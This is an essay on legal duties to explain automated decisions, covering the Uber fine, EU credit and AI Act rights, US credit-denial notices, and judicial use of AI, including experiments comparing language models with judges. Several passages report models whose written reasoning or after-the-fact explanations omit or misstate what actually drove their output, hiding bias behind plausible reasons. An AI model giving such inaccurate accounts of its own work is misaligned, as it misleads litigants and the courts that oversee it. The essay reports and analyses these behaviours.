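The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for giving drivers neither an explanation nor a human reviewer for automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

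The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by letting computers decide alone, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about this. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. It says it now uses human review, lets drivers contest suspensions and no longer removes anyone permanently by automated means alone, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026).

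One kind of suspected fraud was taking a needless detour to raise the fare. Suppose a driver took a longer route because the police had closed a bridge. An accurate explanation would tell him that his route was 4 kilometres longer than the shortest one, which he already knows. He needs someone who will listen to him about the bridge, so explanations alone would not have made Uber's practice lawful. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case might not have helped him much either.

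### When a person decides with a system's help

The GDPR right gives people little when an official actually weighs a score along with other evidence. Two newer EU rules cover more of these cases.

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. This is the most useful European right for somebody with good evidence that the system couldn't take into account, such as a signed contract for a new job. It wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone subscription isn't a loan.

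Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most to people like a job applicant whom a manager rejected after seeing a computer's ranking. Because she can ask about the decision as well as the system, the answer may have to include the manager's own reasons.

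It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the provision that defines a high-risk system. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, the right is hard to use without that definition.

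### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before explainable AI became a field. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove how the lender made it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, so that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

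The reasons a lender gives for denying credit can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But it must name the factors that actually affected the decision, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example of such a factor.

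The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Payment record | 15 | 25 | 22 |
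| Time at address | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 68 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in her payment record (10 points) when she is compared with people who barely passed, but in income (12 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Two lenders using the same points table could therefore give her different main reasons and both follow the rule. The first comparison is more useful to her if she wants to pass next time.

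The notice rule is part of a law against discrimination, so it also helps keep decisions in line with people's values, the second reason for explanations. Having to name a factor makes it harder for a lender to silently refuse people because of their race or sex, though the lender doesn't have to defend the factors it names.

Colorado tried to extend such duties to jobs, housing, insurance and other fields. As passed in 2024, its AI act required an institution to give reasons for an unfavourable decision, say how far an AI system had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. Where applicable, people could correct their data and appeal. Companies didn't have to reveal trade secrets, so the act gave people less than the CJEU gave CK. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued the state, arguing that the act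 violates the right to free speech. California's privacy regulator has issued separate rules on automated decisions, whose duties begin in January 2027.

### Accurate explanations that don't help

A company may be able to send someone a correct explanation that leaves them no better off. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, collects several recent papers that make this complaint. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The blog also cites Freiesleben and colleagues, who argue that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

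A bank might send a refused borrower a feature attribution that reads "income −12, credit history −8, address −5". Even if these numbers are exactly what the method produced, she can't tell from them which income the bank had on file, what she would need to earn, or why her address matters. She therefore can't use the document to challenge the refusal, although the bank can show it to an inspector.

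The best reply is that the bank has not complied. The CJEU requires an explanation that lets people understand and challenge the decision, and the German court rejected SCHUFA's table of ratings without requiring proof that the ratings were false. On this reading, the law already forbids empty explanations, and the fault lies with companies that use whatever their software prints out. This seems right about the law, at least in the EU, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a borrower has to recognise that her explanation is inadequate and then find someone to enforce the rule. CK's dispute over 10 euros a month took years and went to the EU's highest court.

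The reply is also stronger for some mistakes than for others. The law handles wrong entries in a file fairly well, since people can see their data and have errors corrected. If the model never considered a relevant fact, they can use their rights to give their view and get a human review. But none of these rules clearly requires a bank to tell a borrower that most of its equally good models would have approved her loan, even though Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence against the refusal.

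Objections of principle are even harder to raise. Suppose CK learned that her address had counted against her, that the agency had recorded it correctly, and that people in her area do default more often. She might still think it wrong to judge her by her neighbours. The agency would have explained what it did, and the GDPR right wouldn't require it to justify the practice. To stop it, she would have to show that it broke another law, such as a ban on discrimination, or persuade legislators to forbid it.

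## Reason-giving when courts use AI

A court owes the parties a fuller explanation than a credit agency owed CK. A judge has to give reasons that support her ruling, and the losing side can usually ask a higher court to examine them. Judges now use AI to research law, assess evidence and draft judgments, so the reasons in a judgment may no longer be the ones behind the ruling, or may not be the judge's own.

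### The duty to state reasons

In Europe, this duty comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The article doesn't mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights treats them as an essential part of a fair trial. Judges must answer arguments that could change the result, but not everything a party says. Suppose a man accused of burglary produces a train ticket as evidence that he was in another town that night, and also complains that the police were rude to him. The court can ignore the complaint, but convicting him without mentioning the ticket in its judgment would probably breach Article 6.

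The European minimum requires a judgment to contain reasons but doesn't require them to be correct, and a language model could easily meet it. A model asked to draft a conviction that deals with the ticket would write a sensible paragraph about why the ticket proves little. The judgment might then comply with Article 6 even though no person had thought about the ticket.

Article 6 also entitles the parties to see relevant material that the court holds. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) note in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that no case has yet clarified what either duty means for courts that use AI. For example, a defendant might argue that he should see a model's summary of the evidence, and the court might reply that the summary is more like the judge's private notes.

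### What reasons do

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) describe four functions that lawyers want reasons to serve. Reasons improve decisions, because a judge who expects to defend her ruling takes more care over it. They support fair procedure by showing the losing side what to challenge. Giving reasons also shows respect for the parties and the judge as people who can act on reasons. Finally, reasons strengthen the court's authority by making it accountable and by guiding others, since a reason usually covers more cases than the decision it supports.

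These functions overlap with the three reasons for wanting explanations of algorithmic decisions:

| What a judge's reasons do | What this helps people do |
|---|---|
| Make the judge decide carefully | Get correct results that fit their values |
| Show the losing side what to challenge | Correct mistakes and keep some control |
| Respect the parties | Take part in the decision as people who can answer an argument |
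| Support the court's authority | Hold the court to account |
| Guide later cases | Plan, and object to a rule they think is wrong |

Giving reasons shows respect for the people affected, which matters even when nobody can change the result. A supreme court explains its rulings even though the losing side cannot appeal. The loser can still criticise the ruling in public, and the court has at least treated her as someone it must answer to.

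### The case against machine explanations

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations from software can't perform most of these functions, because reason-giving works by restraining the person who makes the decision. A judge who has to write reasons slows down. She worries about a higher court reversing her and about what her colleagues will think, so she looks for a decision she can defend. A prediction program has no reputation to protect. A separate method such as SHAP can explain the program's output afterwards, but that explanation doesn't change the output.

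Juries fit this account because they give no reasons, and the law instead restrains them by making them deliberate together. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) makes the argument at greater length and concludes that legislators took a tool designed for one person answering another and applied it to machines that it doesn't fit.

The person who loses the case also gets less from a machine explanation than from a judge's reasons. She would need an expert to interpret a chart of feature attributions, and the institution supplying the chart may not want her to challenge the result. The researchers also doubt that a machine can show anyone respect, though they leave that question to philosophers.

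The last is authority, where they think machine explanations work too well. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of several hundred papers on explanation. Over the decades it covered, research on making systems transparent had levelled off or fallen, while research on winning users' trust and persuading them had grown sharply. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, but admit they have no alternative to offer.

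The argument is strongest against a program that decides alone, but most courts use AI to assist a judge, who still has to sign the ruling and may worry about an appeal. Explanations can also restrain the people who choose and build a system. Caruana's colleagues abandoned their neural network after reading one rule about asthma, although the rule's discovery did not change the network. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that designers might respond this way but expect the effect to be small.

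Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2023, one could say that prediction programs made no use of the explanations that other methods produced for them. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and what they write can change the answer. Asking such a model for reasons may therefore improve its decision, even though tests with planted hints show that the written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the decision.

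### Reasons that a party can attack

A better response is to build software whose output depends on legal arguments that people can dispute. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) favours this approach because legal rules have exceptions and lawyers argue about which rule takes priority. A program can store a precedent as three rules. One favours the claimant, another favours the defendant, and the third determines which takes priority when they conflict.

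In a common version of the method, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, and the program has three arguments:

- A: She owes three months' rent, so he may evict her.
- B: The heating was broken, so she was entitled to withhold the rent. This attacks A.
- C: She never told him about the heating, so she was not entitled to withhold it. This attacks B.

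Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. That leaves A with no accepted argument against it, and the landlord wins. But if the tenant reads the arguments and finds the email in which she reported the fault, she can add a fourth:

- D: She told him on 3 March. This attacks C.

The program now accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A, and the tenant wins.

These reasons do constrain the decision, because the program calculates its result from them. The tenant might have learned from a feature attribution that "communication history" counted against her. With the list of arguments, she can see which claim to disprove and what will happen if she does. She can also see which facts make no difference and avoid spending the hearing on them.

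However, someone has to turn a messy file into arguments and decide which ones defeat which. If a language model does this, it may leave out the heating, and the program will then reason correctly from an incomplete list. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that putting cases into a formal structure is complex, and they list tests in real courts among the work still to do. The program also can't decide whether a tenant's right to a warm home should outweigh a landlord's right to notice. Someone has to write that priority into the rules, and the tenant may want to dispute that person's choice.

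### Research, evidence and drafts

Whether a judge can still give her own reasons depends on which part of the work she gives to an AI. Legal research causes the fewest problems, because she can read the cases the AI finds and rely on them directly. If the AI has invented a case, she will find out when she looks it up. She is less likely to notice a real case that the AI missed, although the losing side's lawyer might.

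Judges find it harder to give reasons when software produces the evidence. Cofone (2021), in *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, describes TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses DNA samples that are very small or contain DNA from several people. A judge can write that the result links the defendant to the crime scene, but she may be unable to explain how the program separated his DNA from everyone else's. Her reason for accepting the result is then a reason for trusting the program, such as its record on samples whose sources were known. To challenge that reason, the defence needs to know about the tests and whether they included samples as poor as the one in the case.

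A judge who decides a case before asking a language model for a draft can compare the draft with her own reasons, whereas a judge who reads the draft first may adopt its conclusion because it reads well. Writing is also a check, since people sometimes discover that their reasons don't hold together when they try to write them down. A language model can remove that check by writing a competent judgment for either side. The judge could restore some of it by asking for a second draft that reaches the opposite result. If she found both equally convincing, she would know that the first draft hadn't settled the case.

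Metikoš and van Domselaar report a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. In the United States, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS. Law clerks also draft judgments and make mistakes, but a judge can ask a clerk why a paragraph is there and expect an answer based on what the clerk actually did. A model will also generate an explanation if asked, but it may be plausible text that doesn't reflect how the model produced the paragraph.

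### A good judgment may hide what decided the case

INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and to give specific reasons for the result. ADELE, which Italian and Bulgarian judges have tried out, predicts how cases will end but gives only a general explanation of how it works. INACIA's explanations are more useful to someone who wants to object to a result. But Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether such reasons must describe what happened inside the system or only be plausible.

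Whether a ruling's stated reasons must reflect how the AI model reached it depends on what people need the reasons for. Suppose a model drafts a ruling to evict a tenant and cites only her unpaid rent and her failure to report faults in writing. An appeal court can decide whether those reasons support eviction without knowing how the model reached them, and other tenants can learn from them to report faults in writing. But suppose the model would have ruled for her if she had a more familiar surname. If the stated reasons are legally sound, her appeal will fail and she will never learn about the discrimination.

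Metikoš and van Domselaar connect this question to different theories of fair procedure. In some theories, a party's challenge matters because it corrects errors. In others, it matters because it respects her dignity or, in what they call relational theories, her standing in the community. They suggest that relational theories could protect challenges best, because they focus on whether people can use an explanation in practice. A false account seems hard to defend on any of these theories, because it leads the tenant to argue against a reason that made no difference, which wastes her appeal and shows her little respect.

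Human judgments can mislead in the same way. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The difference was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. Few judges would write that they had upheld a conviction because the defendant was unpleasant, and some may not have realised that his character had influenced them.

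An opaque model has one advantage over a judge, which is that researchers can test it for hidden preferences by giving it the same file twice with only the surname changed. A judge would remember the first file. But a hidden preference in a model could do more damage, because hundreds of courts might use the same model.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

The war crimes experiment also varied the precedent. Half the judges received one that supported upholding the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight. Law students who decided the same case were more likely to follow it and less influenced by sympathy. When Posner and Saran gave the materials to GPT-4o, its decisions resembled the students', as did those of most of the other models they tried.

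Because war crimes appeals are unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) chose a more ordinary dispute for their second study, *Silicon Formalism*. They reused an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and loss of enjoyment. Kansas capped damages for such harm at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap.

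Judges who imagined sitting in Wyoming had to apply a firm rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which is a looser test. The experimenters designed the case so that this was the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, which made eight versions (2 × 2 × 2).

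The judges followed the law in 52% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time. Only older models that didn't reason before answering did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy influenced neither the judges nor GPT-5 this time. Posner and Saran also found no invented facts or logical errors in GPT-5's reasons.

If GPT-5's answer changes whenever the law changes, and stays the same when only the parties' characters change, then its decision probably depends on the law it cites. This pattern is better evidence of its reasons than any single judgment.

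South Dakota's test calls for judgment, so a judge who chose the other state may have been using her discretion, and the 52% figure doesn't mean that judges ignored the law in nearly half of cases. Posner and Saran add that judges sometimes depart from a rule because it would produce an injustice, and that the law may develop partly through such departures. GPT-5 chose the couple's home state every time, treating a flexible test much like a fixed rule. That is a perfect score in the experiment, but a party with an unusual case might want a judge who would consider an exception.

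In 2021, Cofone thought AI was unlikely to replace judges because machine learning couldn't reason by analogy or use discretion. The experiments count against the first claim, at least where the task is to apply a precedent to new facts, but they hardly test the second. They also supplied all the documents and asked one narrow question, whereas a trial judge has to decide which witness to believe. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Posner and Saran wrote in 2025 about their first study, they concluded that AI should support judges and not try to replicate them. Posner still thought in April 2026 that it was unlikely to replace them soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

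Models can be less consistent when the answer is less clear. Posner and Saran cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had to decide who should win invented disputes. Some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Newer models may do better. But if a model rules for the landlord on Monday and for the tenant on Tuesday in the same case, with good reasons both times, neither set of reasons explains why the loser lost.

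The quality of legal arguments can also sway a model acting as a judge. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found this in every major model they tested, Scottish Legal News reported in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* in June 2026. Courts want judges to respond to good arguments, so this is not always a fault, but it is one when the better argument comes from the side with the more expensive lawyer. The judgment will then repeat that argument as if it had settled the matter.

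### What courts allow

In December 2025, researchers asked a random sample of 502 US federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Of these, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so every day, as LawNext reported in *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, so the true share of users could be lower.

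Rules on AI use differ between judges' offices. A third of the federal judges who replied to a survey permit and even encourage their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Two people with similar cases in the same courthouse might therefore get judgments produced in quite different ways without knowing it.

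European law addresses the AI systems that courts use more than the judges who use them. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the GDPR's right to an explanation would cover only a "robot judge" that decided alone. Once it applies, Article 86 of the AI Act will also cover systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law.

Some legal scholars have considered making judges state in each judgment whether they used AI, for which part of the work, and how far they relied on it. If a judge disclosed that a model had summarised the witness statements, the defendant would know what to check and could do so without understanding the model. Judges might respond by using the same vague wording every time. But giving reasons is supposed to make judges think harder about their decisions, and a judge who had to write that a model proposed the sentence might do so before adopting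 it.

### Do people accept AI-assisted rulings?

Courts also depend on people accepting decisions that go against them. In two experiments, ordinary people thought a case was less fair when it came before an AI judge than when the same case came before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI court gave the party a hearing and when people could understand its decision. People thought the human judge was fairer largely because they believed she would be more accurate and thorough. A separate experiment with 4,250 participants covered three kinds of public decision. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and giving reasons specific to the person removed most of the difference in perceived fairness.

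Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales. The results are reported in a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

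Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among participants who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them.

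A general description of how an AI system works reduced participants' wish to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for an explanation of the actual recommendation. The general description is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so it gives the losing side no evidence about their own case. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to come from people examining the ruling and finding it sound. This is close to what Wasserman Rozen and colleagues feared, although the participants were imagining a loss and might behave differently after a real one.

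People expect AI to justify its decisions. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two online experiments in the United States with about 200 people each. Each participant read eight short accounts of bail cases, based on real defendants in Broward County, half involving an AI program and half a human judge. The AI or human advised a judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the AI's or human's responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3.

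Survey participants supported the duty to justify the advice or decision more than any other kind of responsibility, for both AI and humans. They expected slightly less justification from an AI adviser than from a human one, a difference of 0.167 points, but the difference between AI and human decision-makers was not significant. The participants were younger and more liberal than the American public. The result also shows only that people want a justification, not what kind would satisfy them or whether they could tell a good one from a bad one.

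Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, suggest that explaining the system alone may not be enough, because people tend to see a decision-making system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it. A defendant who asks why the software rated him as dangerous may really be asking why the court thinks it right to treat him this way, a question only the court can answer.

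None of these experiments shows that a ruling was correct, and greater acceptance can do harm when it wasn't. Suppose 1,000 people lose AI-assisted cases, 100 of them wrongly, and the appeal court corrects every wrong ruling that reaches it. Without explanations, half of them appeal. One court then introduces a reassuring explanation that puts everyone off equally, and another introduces an informative one that helps people see whether they have a case:

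| Explanation | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Other appeals | Wrong rulings left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Reassuring | 40 | 360 | 60 |
| Informative | 80 | 320 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 400, but the first leaves ten more people with a wrong ruling and the second leaves thirty fewer. A court that counted only appeals couldn't distinguish between them. This is a real risk. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that justice systems measure AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems. To find out which kind of explanation it was using, a court would need independent judges to re-examine a sample of its rulings, including those nobody had appealed.
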